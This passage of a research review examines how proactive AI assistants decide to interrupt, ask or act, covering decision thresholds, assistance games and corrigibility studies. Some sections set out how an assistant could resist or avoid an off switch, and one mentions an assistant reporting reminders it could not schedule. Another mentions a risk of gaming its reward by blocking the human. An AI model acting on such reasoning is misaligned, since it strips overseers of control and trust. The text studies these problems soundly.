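Small edits can also add up. Suppose the assistant suggests forty edits over a week, each removing a hedge to save a line. The student accepts them one at a time, and each seems harmless because plenty of other hedges remain. By Friday the paper fits on eight pages and has no hedges left. The student could have undone any of the edits, but would have had to compare Friday's draft with Monday's to see the problem.

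## Deciding whether to act, ask or wait

Each of those forty suggestions began with a decision to offer help instead of staying quiet. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) set out a rule for such decisions. A *mixed-initiative* interface lets either the person or the software initiate an action. Horvitz's example was LookOut, a program that checked each email a person opened in Microsoft Outlook and estimated how likely they were to want to schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar with a draft appointment filled in.

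### A rule for interrupting

There are four possible outcomes, because the user either wants the help or doesn't, and the assistant either offers it or stays quiet. Horvitz gives each outcome a value and picks the option with the higher expected value. Gumbo, the assistant that Shaikh and colleagues built on their General User Model, does this with three numbers:

- **B** is the benefit of help that the user wants.
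- **F** is the cost of an unwanted interruption.
- **M** is the cost of missing a chance to help.

Staying quiet when the user wants nothing costs nothing. If p is the probability that the user would find the help useful, then

value of interrupting = pB − (1 − p)F

value of staying quiet = −pM

Interrupting is better when pB − (1 − p)F is greater than −pM. Collecting the terms that contain p gives p(B + F + M) > F, so the assistant should

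interrupt when p > F / (B + F + M)

In the worked example, the probability that the student wanted to shorten the draft was 52% after the three deletions. Suppose a useful suggestion gains 4 points, an unwanted one loses 3 and a missed chance loses 1. The threshold for acting is then 3/8, or 37.5%, so the assistant should suggest a cut. Now suppose the assistant would edit the file itself. A wrong edit could remove text the student needs without their noticing, so let F, the loss from an unwanted action, rise from 3 to 12. The threshold rises to 12/17, or about 71%, so the assistant should leave the file alone.

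An assistant has the same evidence about the user's goal whether it suggests a change or makes the edit itself, so using a single confidence threshold for both would lead it to offer too few suggestions or make too many edits.

The losses also change from moment to moment. Horvitz points out that an interruption does more harm when someone is concentrating, and less on a large screen, where a new window covers less of their work. Missing a chance to help does more harm when they are in a hurry. These effects can offset each other. The night before the deadline, the student might lose 5 from a missed chance instead of 1, which would lower the threshold for a suggestion to 25%. But if they are also concentrating so hard that they would lose 6 from an unwanted suggestion, the threshold is 40%, slightly higher than on an ordinary day.

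### Where the numbers come from

LookOut came with default values, and users could change them or set the thresholds directly. Gumbo uses a language model to generate all of these values. Whenever the system infers something new about the user, the model writes five suggestions and estimates the chance that the user would find each one valuable. In response to a separate prompt, it rates from 1 to 10 how helpful the suggestion would be, how disruptive it would be, and how serious it would be to withhold it if the user needed it.

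This means nobody has to supply the benefits and drawbacks of each kind of help, as earlier systems required. But nothing ties the ratings to how much an interruption disrupts this particular person. A model biased towards helping will probably overrate the benefit and underrate the disruption, and both errors lower the threshold for interrupting. If it rated the student's suggestion 8 for benefit, 1 for disruption and 4 for the harm of a missed chance to help, the threshold would be 1/13, and the assistant would interrupt even if the suggestion had only an 8% chance of being useful.

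The 1-to-10 rating scale also limits the threshold. Since F can't exceed 10, the threshold can't exceed 10/12, or 83%. That is high enough for suggestions but not for something like sending the paper to the conference. As a separate safeguard for such cases, Gumbo should only carry out tasks without irreversible side effects. For example, it may look for shops that rent suits but not order a suit.

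Shaikh and colleagues found that too many suggestions still passed the test. They think this is because the test applies to each suggestion separately, although the tenth interruption in an hour is more annoying than the first. They added a limit of one suggestion a minute, which would still allow 480 in an eight-hour day.

In the five-day study, participants rated a quarter of Gumbo's suggestions strong or excellent. Many of the poorer ones came from offering help too readily, with things people were just finishing or had already done.

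Another 21% of suggestions had the right idea but failed in execution. One participant wanted to watch a basketball game discreetly during work, and Gumbo reported that it had scheduled reminders, though it had no access to notifications. The rule should account for such failures. If half of the suggestions the student wants would fail and be worth nothing, the effective benefit falls from 4 to 2 and the threshold rises to 50%, so a probability of 52% barely justifies making a suggestion.

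Failed help can still be useful. One participant had been putting off a podcast that their advisor recommended. They called Gumbo's notes connecting it to their research "total garbage", but the reminder got them to listen, and they then worked on the ideas for hours.

### Waiting for more evidence

The rule compares interrupting now with not interrupting at all, but an assistant can often wait and decide later. When the student opened the data file, the probability that they wanted to shorten the draft fell from 52% to 14%, well below the threshold for a suggestion. An assistant that had waited for that action would not have offered cuts to someone who was checking whether a claim was true. Waiting also takes none of the student's attention. But help can come too late, for example after the student has submitted the paper.

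Horvitz's LookOut program recorded how long people spent on a message before they opened the calendar. They spent longer on longer messages, up to a point, and the program used this pattern to decide how many seconds to wait before offering help.

Another of Horvitz's principles is to do less when uncertain. If LookOut couldn't work out the day and time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. Likewise, an assistant that isn't sure whether the student is short of space could display the page count instead of proposing a cut. If the student were instead withdrawing a claim, seeing the page count would do almost no harm.

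Waiting doesn't help much if the assistant misreads the new evidence. With the same penalties as before, the 75% probability that the student is withdrawing the claim is high enough for the assistant to edit the abstract itself. But that figure depends on a guessed likelihood. The lower guess considered earlier reduces it to 37%, which is just too low even for a suggestion, so the assistant would say nothing.

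### When a question is worth its cost

Asking the user is a third option. Suppose that a question costs the student q in time and attention, whatever their goal, and that they answer it correctly. If they do want a shorter draft, the assistant then provides the full benefit B, so the value of asking is pB − q. Comparing this with the other two options gives two thresholds:

ask instead of staying quiet when p > q / (B + M)

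act instead of asking when p > 1 − q / F

Horvitz derives a pair of thresholds like these from more general values. With q = 2 and the earlier costs, the student's case looks like this:

| Option | If the student wants a shorter draft | If they don't | Expected value at p = 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay quiet | −1 | 0 | −0.52 |
| Ask "Are you trying to shorten this?" | 2 | −2 | 0.08 |
| Suggest a cut | 4 | −3 | 0.64 |
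| Edit the file | 4 | −12 | −3.68 |

The assistant should ask before making an edit when the probability is between 40% and 83%. Asking before making a suggestion is never the best option with these numbers, because the student can turn down a suggestion almost as easily as answer a question.

The assistant has to choose what to ask as well as whether to ask. Asking "Are you trying to shorten this?" achieves nothing if the answer is no. The assistant could instead ask whether the student is saving space, clarifying the argument or dropping the claim. If it could then provide help worth 4 for any of these goals, asking would be worth 4 − 2 = 2, about three times as much as suggesting a cut.

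Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied both choices with a robot that helps someone cook. The person gives a vague preference, such as "something sweet and healthy", and starts work. The system, BALI, keeps a list of dishes they might be making, with a probability for each. It measures its uncertainty by *entropy*:

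H = −Σ p(goal) × log p(goal)

Entropy is zero when one goal is certain and reaches its maximum, log n, when all n goals are equally likely. BALI asks a question when

H > C × log n

where C is the cost of interrupting. The cost is highest immediately after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum, which discourages the robot from asking several in a row.

The entropy over the three goals is 93% of its maximum after the student's three deletions, and falls to 67% after they open the data file. With C at 0.8, the assistant would ask a question after the deletions but not after the student opens the file.

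To choose a question, BALI estimates how much the answer would reduce the entropy, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Asking the student "Are you trying to save space?" would remove about 1.0 bit, since the chance of a yes is close to half. Asking "Do you still believe the claim about older adults?" would remove about 0.85. But the second question could still be better, because missing a withdrawn claim may leave a false statement in the abstract, while missing a page limit leaves the student with some tidying. Entropy doesn't measure this difference in harm. Choosing questions by entropy can also lead the assistant to ask when every likely goal calls for the same help.

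Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulated cooking sessions, which averaged 23 steps. With about two questions per session, BALI's top guess was right at 75% of steps, compared with 58% without questions. Unnecessary steps fell from 4.9 to 4.1 per session, and to 3.1 with a larger language model.

The benefit of asking questions depended heavily on what BALI knew about cooking. When Ghose and colleagues gave it a list of all 30 possible recipes, asking questions raised its accuracy only from 63% to 64%. When they also gave it many ways of making each recipe, asking questions raised its accuracy from 68% to 95%. Knowing how people make each recipe probably helped BALI work out which recipes an answer ruled out.

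The simulated cook always answered, never made a mistake and never changed their mind. The researchers also chose the penalty for each interruption, so the results don't show how many questions a real person would tolerate. Three trials used real people, all from the research group. In one, a participant asked for "something healthy" and fetched vegetables that would have suited several dishes. The robot asked whether they would use the pan or the bowl, and the answer "the bowl" was enough for it to infer a salad. A concrete question like this is easier to answer than "What are you making?" For the student, the equivalent might be "Should the abstract still mention older adults?"

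A little evidence from office work comes from the Gumbo study, where one participant preparing a presentation wanted the assistant to ask when it was unsure, for example about whether they already knew PowerPoint. They thought they would have been happier with the resulting suggestion. But they acknowledged that Gumbo's unconfirmed assumptions had led to useful suggestions, so more questions wouldn't always have helped.

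### Learning from acceptance and dismissal

Instead of estimating the costs of interruption in advance, an assistant can learn when a particular person wants help. Coco, the desktop assistant from Shao and colleagues, does this in four steps:

1. A model on the user's computer reads recent screenshots. It writes down what the user is doing, their likely immediate goal, and whether to offer help, with a reason.
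2. If the decision is yes, Coco offers help, and the user engages with it or dismisses it.
3. The model later goes back over its decisions. It keeps each yes that the user welcomed and changes each yes that they dismissed to a no, revising its description of the situation to match.
4. Coco learns from the corrected records, either by fine-tuning the model or by updating a list of written rules in its prompt.

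Like a rejected edit, a dismissal is weak evidence about the user's goal. If the student dismissed the suggestion because they don't want a shorter paper, the assistant should lower p, but if they were just in the middle of a sentence, it should raise F for that moment. If it mistakes bad timing for lack of interest, it could wrongly conclude that this student never wants help with length.

Learning from dismissals also pushes an assistant towards silence. Suppose Coco makes ten offers of help in a day and the user dismisses seven. Those seven decisions to offer help change from yes to no, and the other three stay yes. When Coco says nothing, the user has nothing to accept or dismiss, so no correction can change a no to a yes. The next day Coco makes fewer offers, gets less feedback, and has even less chance of discovering help that the user would have welcomed.

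Shao and colleagues therefore have the model search the record for missed chances to help. It looks for signs that the user later needed help, such as repeating the same operation, getting stuck or turning to an AI tool. The prompt requires at least three observations as evidence and excludes small problems such as a single typo. The model then looks for the earliest moment when it had decided against offering help but could already have inferred the need. If it is at least 75% confident, it changes that decision to offering help.

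If the student spends an hour trimming sentences in four sections and then asks a chatbot to shorten a paragraph, this process might mark the end of the second section as the moment to offer help. It can't find needs that never show up in behaviour, such as correcting an abstract that still makes a withdrawn claim. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the search finds possible chances to help, not confirmed preferences, and they rely on correcting it with users' reactions to later offers.

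Ten people used Coco on their own computers for a week. The researchers counted three events: a thumbs-up on a suggestion (a hit), a thumbs-down or a dismissal without opening it (a false alarm), and a direct request for help while Coco was silent (a miss). They combined the counts into an F1 score for each person:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

For example, 2 hits, 12 false alarms and 4 misses give 0.20, while 8 hits, 11 false alarms and 4 misses give 0.52. The average across the ten participants rose from 0.199 to 0.515 over the week.

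That is a large improvement, but much of it came from six of the ten people, who scored zero on the first day because they received no helpful suggestions. If 0.199 was that day's average, the other four already averaged about 0.50. All six later got suggestions they rated as helpful, so Coco did adapt to them. It is less clear how much it improved for the other four.

The score also leaves out some failures. Shao and colleagues point out that people may want help without asking for it, so the count of misses is probably too low. If participants grew tired of asking, the score would rise even if Coco got no better. The study had no comparison group using a version that didn't learn. F1 also gives false alarms and misses the same weight, whereas in the student's example an unwanted suggestion was three times as bad as a missed chance.

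A separate test with simulated users shows who benefits most from this kind of learning. The four users ranged from one who wanted AI to do as much as possible ("automation first") to one who wanted help only when stuck ("learning-oriented"). These are the F1 scores for the same small model that ran in the week-long study, which also learned by updating written rules:

| Simulated user | Before learning | After learning |
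|---|---|---|
| Eager hands-on | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Automation first | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| Reserved draft | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Learning-oriented | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The untrained model hardly ever offered help, so it had the most to learn about users who wanted frequent help. It made no progress with the learning-oriented user. The average false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 25%. An assistant that learns this way might therefore adapt quickly to users who want frequent help but continue to annoy those who mostly want to be left alone.

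With longer use, an assistant may learn finer distinctions about when to help. One of the researchers ran Coco for a week and then read the rules it had written. By the second day, it had learned that a visible "TODO" often meant help would be welcome. By the fifth, it had learned to help when the researcher was filling in a "TODO" but not when they were scrolling through the whole document. By the seventh, it distinguished between writing new material, where the researcher welcomed help, and adding content they had already checked, which they preferred to do alone. The rules are in plain English, so a user can read them and spot a wrong one.

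### What developers tell models about unstated goals

Companies also give their models written guidance on what to do about goals that nobody has stated. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude’s Constitution*, describe how Anthropic wants its models to behave and distinguish several things that a user may want:

- **Immediate desires** are what the user is asking for, read "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed.
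- **Final goals** are the deeper reasons for the request. If Claude is fixing one bug and notices another, it should mention the second but not necessarily fix it.
- **Background desiderata** are standards that the user might never think to mention, such as keeping the code in the same programming language.

Claude should consider people's long-term wellbeing and respect their right to make their own decisions. It should look for the most plausible interpretation of what they want, without assuming too much about what they "really" want, and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Askell and Carlsmith also list asking more questions than necessary in simple tasks among the habits that make Claude annoying.

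The advice about bugs fits the rule for interrupting. Mentioning a second bug wastes a few seconds of the user's time if they don't care about it, while an unwanted fix could break something, so Claude needs less confidence to mention the bug than to fix it. By the same reasoning, if the student asks an assistant to tighten a paragraph, it should point out that the abstract still makes the claim about older adults, but not edit the abstract.

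These distinctions are harder to apply when the assistant acts without being asked. Askell and Carlsmith introduce them for cases where Claude has a task or instructions to interpret. A proactive assistant that sees only three deletions has to guess the user's immediate desire as well as their final goal.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgement where instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. A new subsection, "consider context carefully", covers how models should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The revision also adds defaults on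 supporting people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

The new subsection is especially relevant to assistants that keep a user model. To follow the guidance well, such an assistant would have to consider how far to trust a stored entry such as "prefers to cut hedges" before acting on it.

Both companies rely largely on the model's judgement instead of a formula. When Anthropic published the constitution in January 2026, it said it wanted models to apply broad principles in new situations rather than follow specific rules mechanically. This approach can handle cases that no formula would cover, but makes it harder to predict when a model will interrupt, ask or act.

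Good examples could reduce that uncertainty. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the revised document similar to the previous one in philosophy and practice, and thinks many of its new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases. The student's deletions would make a harder example, because a sensible assistant could suggest a cut, ask about the claim, or wait to see which file the student opens next.

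## Assistants that stay uncertain about the goal

Rules like Horvitz's treat inferring a goal and acting on it as separate jobs. An *assistance game* combines the two. It is a model in which a human and an assistant share one goal that only the human knows at the start. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined it with these parts:

- a set of states, such as every possible version of the student's draft
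- a set of actions for each player (the student can edit or answer a question, and the assistant can edit, ask or wait)
- a rule giving the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state, a_H and a_R are the human's and the assistant's actions, and θ (theta) stands for what the human wants
- starting probabilities for the state and θ, and a discount factor for later rewards

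In each round, both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. Both receive the same reward, but only the human knows θ. The assistant therefore has to maximise a total reward that it can't calculate, and it can improve its estimate only by learning about the human.

This setup gives the assistant a reason to watch, ask and accept correction without a separate bonus for any of them. If the student undoes an edit, the assistant learns something about θ that improves its later edits. The setup also gives the human a reason to teach. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning leaves this out because it assumes that people act as if nobody were watching.

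Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show the difference with a human who can make two office supplies and an assistant that can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the human and a staple 0.48. Considering only their own output, the human would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The assistant would infer a preference for paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. If the human made one of each instead, their own work would be worth 0.04 less, but the assistant would infer that they value both and make 50 of each, worth 50, which is 3.2 more than the 90 paperclips.

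Finding the best strategies for both players is hard, even though the assistant can base its decisions only on the current state and its probabilities for θ. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found an exponentially faster method that also works for humans who aren't perfectly rational. In their solutions, the human taught the assistant, and the assistant interpreted the human's actions as teaching.

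### Why an uncertain assistant lets itself be stopped

The student can correct an assistant only if it accepts being stopped. An assistant with a fixed objective has a reason to resist, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies whether uncertainty about the objective removes that reason. In the game, the assistant can act straight away, bypassing the human; propose the action and let the human either allow it or switch the assistant off; or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

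Suppose the assistant has prepared an edit that deletes a paragraph. As before, the edit is worth 4 if the student wants it and −12 if they don't. The last column assumes that the student makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, whether the edit is good or bad.

| Probability that the student wants the edit | Act without asking | Propose it to a student who never errs | Propose it to a student who errs 10% of the time |
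|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | −3.68 | 2.08 | 1.30 |
| 90% | 2.40 | 3.60 | 3.12 |
| 99% | 3.84 | 3.96 | 3.55 |
| 100% | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.60 |

A student who never errs will stop the edit exactly when it is bad, so proposing it is never worse than the alternatives. Proposing is strictly better as long as the assistant thinks the edit could be good or bad. If the assistant is 90% confident the edit is good, proposing gains 1.2 over acting directly, because it avoids a 10% chance of losing 12. At 99% the gain is 0.12, and at 100% it is zero.

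If the student sometimes makes mistakes, the gain can become negative. With these numbers, the assistant does better by acting without asking once its confidence passes 27/28, or about 96%, because the good edits the student would wrongly reject then outweigh the bad ones they would catch.

For an assistant whose uncertainty about the action's value follows a bell curve, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula:

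incentive to defer = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(overruled)

Here μ is the action's expected value and σ² is the variance of the assistant's estimate. π′ is the rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises. The last term is what the assistant would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. The assistant therefore benefits from deferring when it is very uncertain and the human's decisions depend strongly on whether the action is good.

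Sometimes a machine should not defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. However, a wrongly confident assistant will also refuse to defer to a competent adult. In the student example, 99% confidence justifies ignoring the student only if the assistant is right 99% of the time when it is that confident. But making an assistant less sure than the evidence warrants makes its help less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

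The assistant may also misjudge the student because it lacks information they have. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistant in this kind of game will shut down when it should if four conditions hold, including that the human never requests a shutdown unnecessarily and that the assistant knows everything the human has observed. An office assistant will often lack that knowledge. If the supervisor has just told the student in the corridor that the paragraph is essential, a sudden order to stop may look like a mistake to the assistant.

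### What happens when the assistant has learned all it can

In the simple off-switch game, the assistant can learn about the goal only by seeing whether the human stops it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs from those sources, and then decide. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls this the problem of *fully updated deference* and sees it as a basic flaw in relying on uncertainty. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection and prints an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, a co-author of both 2016 papers.

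According to this argument, an assistant defers because the human knows something about the goal that it doesn't. It can learn most of this by watching and asking. Once it expects to learn nothing more, an order to stop gives it no useful information, so it has no reason to obey. A capable assistant could foresee this. From its point of view, the best plan would then be to avoid being switched off now, learn the rest, and pursue whatever goal it ends up with.

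This would do little harm if the assistant ended up with the right goal. The danger is that its way of learning from people may be wrong. Suppose an assistant assumes that every edit is meant to shorten the paper and is uncertain only about which passages matter least. It would ask the student about those passages and listen to the answers. But if the student shouted "stop", it would conclude that it had picked the wrong paragraph and go on to another, because it doesn't consider that the student might not want the paper shortened.

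Russell replies that an assistant could become certain of a very bad goal only if its designers had given the true goal a starting probability of zero. He adds that people would still be much better off with the assistant than without it if its final goal was slightly wrong but gave them 99.9% of the possible benefit. Yudkowsky answers that the assistant doesn't have to become certain, because it will stop investigating when more evidence isn't worth the effort and then act on the average of the goals it still considers possible. He expects that average to be far from what people want under any learning rule that anyone can currently write down.

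According to Astral Codex Ten, the main question is whether an assistant can form a wrong model of human goals that no evidence will correct. The earlier results on misspecification suggest that it can. They also weaken Russell's 99.9% reply, which measures the error by how much benefit people lose. A designer can't observe that loss in advance, and in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an objective that omits a single attribute can cause unlimited losses. However, Yudkowsky's argument is about a machine capable enough to resist being switched off and to plan around it. For an assistant that edits drafts, the more immediate risk is that it will interpret a correction too narrowly, such as by moving to another paragraph when told to "stop".

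*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how an ordinary programming error can have the same effect. In one example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a safe action is worth 1. One assistant in ten has a sign error and calculates 2 + 52θ instead. For that assistant, the risky action always appears to be worth at least 2, so it takes that action whatever the human does. In half of those cases θ is 1 and the human loses 50. These losses alone lower the average outcome by 2.5, which is more than the human can gain from all the other cases.

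Adding an off switch doesn't help if the assistant decides whether to obey it, because a faulty assistant will calculate that obeying would be a mistake. If the designers hard-code obedience to the switch, the human can get an average of 0.9 by ordering the safe action and shutting down any assistant that disobeys. But the problem returns if the assistant can avoid situations where the switch works. Rewarding it for shutting down can make even a correct assistant switch itself off. Compensating it for exactly what it loses by shutting down is fragile, because even a small benefit from avoiding the switch is then enough to make the assistant avoid it.

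Before letting the assistant act alone, designers could instead test how well it predicts the human's actions. Carey points out that this fails if the assistant can't tell two actions apart. Suppose the assistant records both deleting a sentence and moving it to the discussion as "remove from this section". It could predict the student's removals perfectly for weeks, then start deleting sentences that the student would have moved.

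Carey therefore wants a small shutdown module that engineers can check thoroughly, that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong, and that the assistant has no incentive to disable. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a related approach. It proves that, across a broad class of situations, no agent that maximises a single total reward can meet all five standard criteria for accepting correction. It instead gives the agent separate rewards in strict order of priority, so that the safety rewards rule out actions such as disabling the switch before the task reward counts.

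*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that researchers disagree about whether ignoring a mistaken shutdown order is a feature or a bug. The answer depends on what the off switch is for. If an order to stop is just advice about the task, a well-informed assistant can reasonably weigh it against other evidence. But people also need a way to stop an assistant whose reasoning has gone wrong, and a switch that depends on that same reasoning can't provide one.

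### Building a house without seeing the plan

For years researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, with at most about 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a game with more than 10^400 possible goals. In a version of Minecraft, a human builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. Both can place or break blocks in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. A correct change adds 1 point to both players' scores and an incorrect one subtracts 1. Digging out the foundation requires little knowledge of the plan, while adding the decorations requires a lot.

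A standard reinforcement learning method failed. Most of the assistant's early changes were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues think the method had to learn to predict the plan and to act on its predictions at the same time, from very noisy rewards. They separated the two by extending AlphaZero, the system that mastered chess and Go. Their neural network produces four outputs:

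1. the probability of each type of block at each position in the finished house
2. the human's likely next action
3. promising actions for the assistant
4. an estimate of the total future reward

The system uses these to simulate many possible sequences of moves before choosing one. It averages the reward for each move over the plans it considers possible, so it never has to settle on a single plan. If the network gives a 70% probability to a stone block at some position, placing one there has an expected immediate reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Each new human action changes the probabilities. In one case the assistant built the walls too high, the human broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant removed the others.

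Training required a simulated human, so Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 sessions with five people and compared eight models of human behaviour. Models that maximised reward alone built much faster than people and predicted human actions badly, and the assistants trained with them did worst. Models that imitated the recordings predicted human actions well but built too slowly because their small errors accumulated. The best results came from a model that combined imitation with planning. It finished 75% of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for real people.

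The researchers compared their assistant with two others, which imitated common ways of training AI products. One learned to predict the builder's next action, like an autocomplete tool. The other was the same model after supervised training on recordings of an expert human assistant. All three worked with the simulated human:

| Assistant | Share of house completed | Human's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
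|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Supervised training | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built a house alone and with each of three assistants. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero 3.1 for helpfulness, the supervised assistant 1.7 and an expert human 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and were impressed by its ability to learn from corrections.

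These results show that the approach can work with real people and with too many possible goals to list. They are weaker evidence that it beats supervised training in general, because the expert had taken part in only nine of the recorded sessions, while the researchers could train AssistanceZero in simulation for as long as they liked. The study also didn't include a version trained on people's ratings, as most chatbots are.

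To try to make the standard method work, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for the blocks it placed correctly. This helped slightly, but they warn that such an assistant might learn to stop the human from building so that it can place the blocks itself. Judging a writing assistant by the share of the text it produces would create a similar incentive.

### Keeping a changing list of goals in words

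The plan in Minecraft stays the same throughout the game, but the student's goals change and can't be written as a grid of blocks. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed θ with a set of goals in ordinary language that can grow or shrink during a conversation. In its example, a user starts with "buy cake ingredients", narrows this to a vanilla cake for 12, and adds "no dairy" when the assistant asks. The reward is the number of current goals the assistant satisfies.

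The GOOD system uses a language model to propose sets of goals after each exchange and to remove those that no longer fit. One version then ranks the remaining sets by comparing them in pairs. The more likely set gets two win points, and the other gets two loss points. If the two seem equally likely, each gets one win point, and if they seem equally unlikely, each gets one loss point. The system acts on sets with a high enough win rate and a low enough variance, and it may talk to the user about the others.

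But a goal's win rate can be much higher than the probability that the user has that goal. In the first example of Bayes' rule, clarity was the most likely goal, with a probability of only 44%. A perfectly accurate judge would choose it over each of the other two goals, so its win rate would be 100%. An assistant that used win rates in the off-switch calculation could therefore be much too willing to act.

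Ma and colleagues tested the ranking separately on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the 20 candidates included the right answer, pairwise comparison always found it, while simpler prompts found it between 56% and 63% of the time. Ranking can't select a goal that is missing from the candidates, and when a model had to generate the candidates itself, accuracy fell to 33%, about the same as answering the question directly.

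In tests on shopping, household robots and programming, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat assistants that worked from the conversation or a summary of it, at a somewhat higher cost. Language models played the users and did most of the scoring. In a small check, human ratings put the methods in roughly the same order. GOOD also scored much higher for interpretability, but this was almost guaranteed because the measure penalised any system that didn't display its goals.

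### When people don't act to be understood

In the assistance game, the person is supposed to teach the assistant their goal, but the student may be thinking only about their paper. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) shows that this limits what an assistant can infer, however competent the person is.

In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes, and each has one block left to place. The first shape needs both blocks at the side. The second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person puts a block at the side. Someone building the first shape would always do this, and someone building the second would do it half the time. If b is the starting probability of the first shape, Bayes' rule gives

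P(first shape | side) = b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

If b is 20%, the result is only 33%, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. Whenever b is below one third, the person can't prevent the mistake. If they put their block on top instead, the robot puts its own at the side and completes the second shape anyway. Assuming the person is more rational doesn't help, since they have already made the best move.

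Lazarski and Fisac fix this by having the robot assume that the person chose the move partly to be understood. Someone who wanted the second shape could have shown it just as easily by putting a block on top, so the robot takes a block at the side to mean the first shape. If the person is perfectly rational, the probability of the first shape rises to 100% after one move, whatever it was before.

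They prove that this gives the best possible result when each goal has its own distinctive action and choosing that action has no downside for the person. They illustrate it with calculations for the block task, not with human participants. The method also requires a known list of goals and a person who follows the same convention as the robot.

An assistant that watches ordinary work has little reason to expect the user's edits to be meant as messages to it. A student who deletes three sentences instead of trimming the footnotes probably isn't sending a message by leaving the footnotes alone. An assistant that assumed the student was could become certain of the wrong goal after one edit. The assumption is more reasonable when the student answers a question or undoes one of the assistant's edits, since those actions are at least partly aimed at the assistant.

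A robot can also make people's ordinary actions more informative. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026), a robot steered a shared task towards points where people with different goals would act differently next. In cooking, it identified the intended meal earlier than methods that relied mostly on observation. The robot had a list of possible goals, and the method assumes that people don't change goals partway through.

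### Helping without inferring a goal

An assistant might avoid many of these problems by not inferring a goal at all. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proposes maximising a person's *empowerment*, which is how much their actions influence what happens later. It measures this by mutual information, or how much knowing one thing tells you about another:

I(a_H; s⁺ | s)

Here a_H is the human's current action, s is the present state and s⁺ is a future state. Suppose the student is equally likely to keep or delete a paragraph. The choice provides one bit of information about the finished paper if the two options lead to different papers, and none if the assistant will rewrite the section the same way regardless. The assistant tries to maximise the sum of these values over time, giving less weight to later ones. The calculation uses the person's actual behaviour rather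 than the greatest influence they could have.

Increasing empowerment guarantees people a minimum average reward over a long enough period, under assumptions that include every state being reachable and people's possible rewards being spread uniformly over all states. The second assumption is far from true of writing, since most possible versions of a paper are nonsense that no student wants. The experiments used a grid with obstacles and the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, so they don't show how well the method works for documents.

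*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to programming. Its assistant, Empower, learns to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. The training method uses a language model to estimate how likely each continuation of human-written code is, then keeps the longest one whose total probability stays above a threshold. For example, if the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the running product is 0.95, 0.86, 0.77 and 0.23. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant learns to stop after the third.

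In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred Empower to a strong alternative. Empower made 38% fewer suggestions, but people accepted them at a 31% higher rate and later deleted 26% less of the text they had accepted. Overall, people probably accepted about a fifth fewer suggestions (0.62 × 1.31 ≈ 0.81). As with Cursor's model, some of the benefit came from making fewer suggestions, but the drop in deleted text suggests that the suggestions were also better.

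Empowerment is a proxy for what a person wants, as Ellis and colleagues acknowledge, and it can be a poor one. The student may want fewer options, for example one finished eight-page draft instead of three promising versions. Predictability is also an imperfect sign that a decision doesn't matter. Like Augment Code's model, an assistant trained to fill in predictable text could put back the claim the student had just removed.

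### How much of this could reach an office

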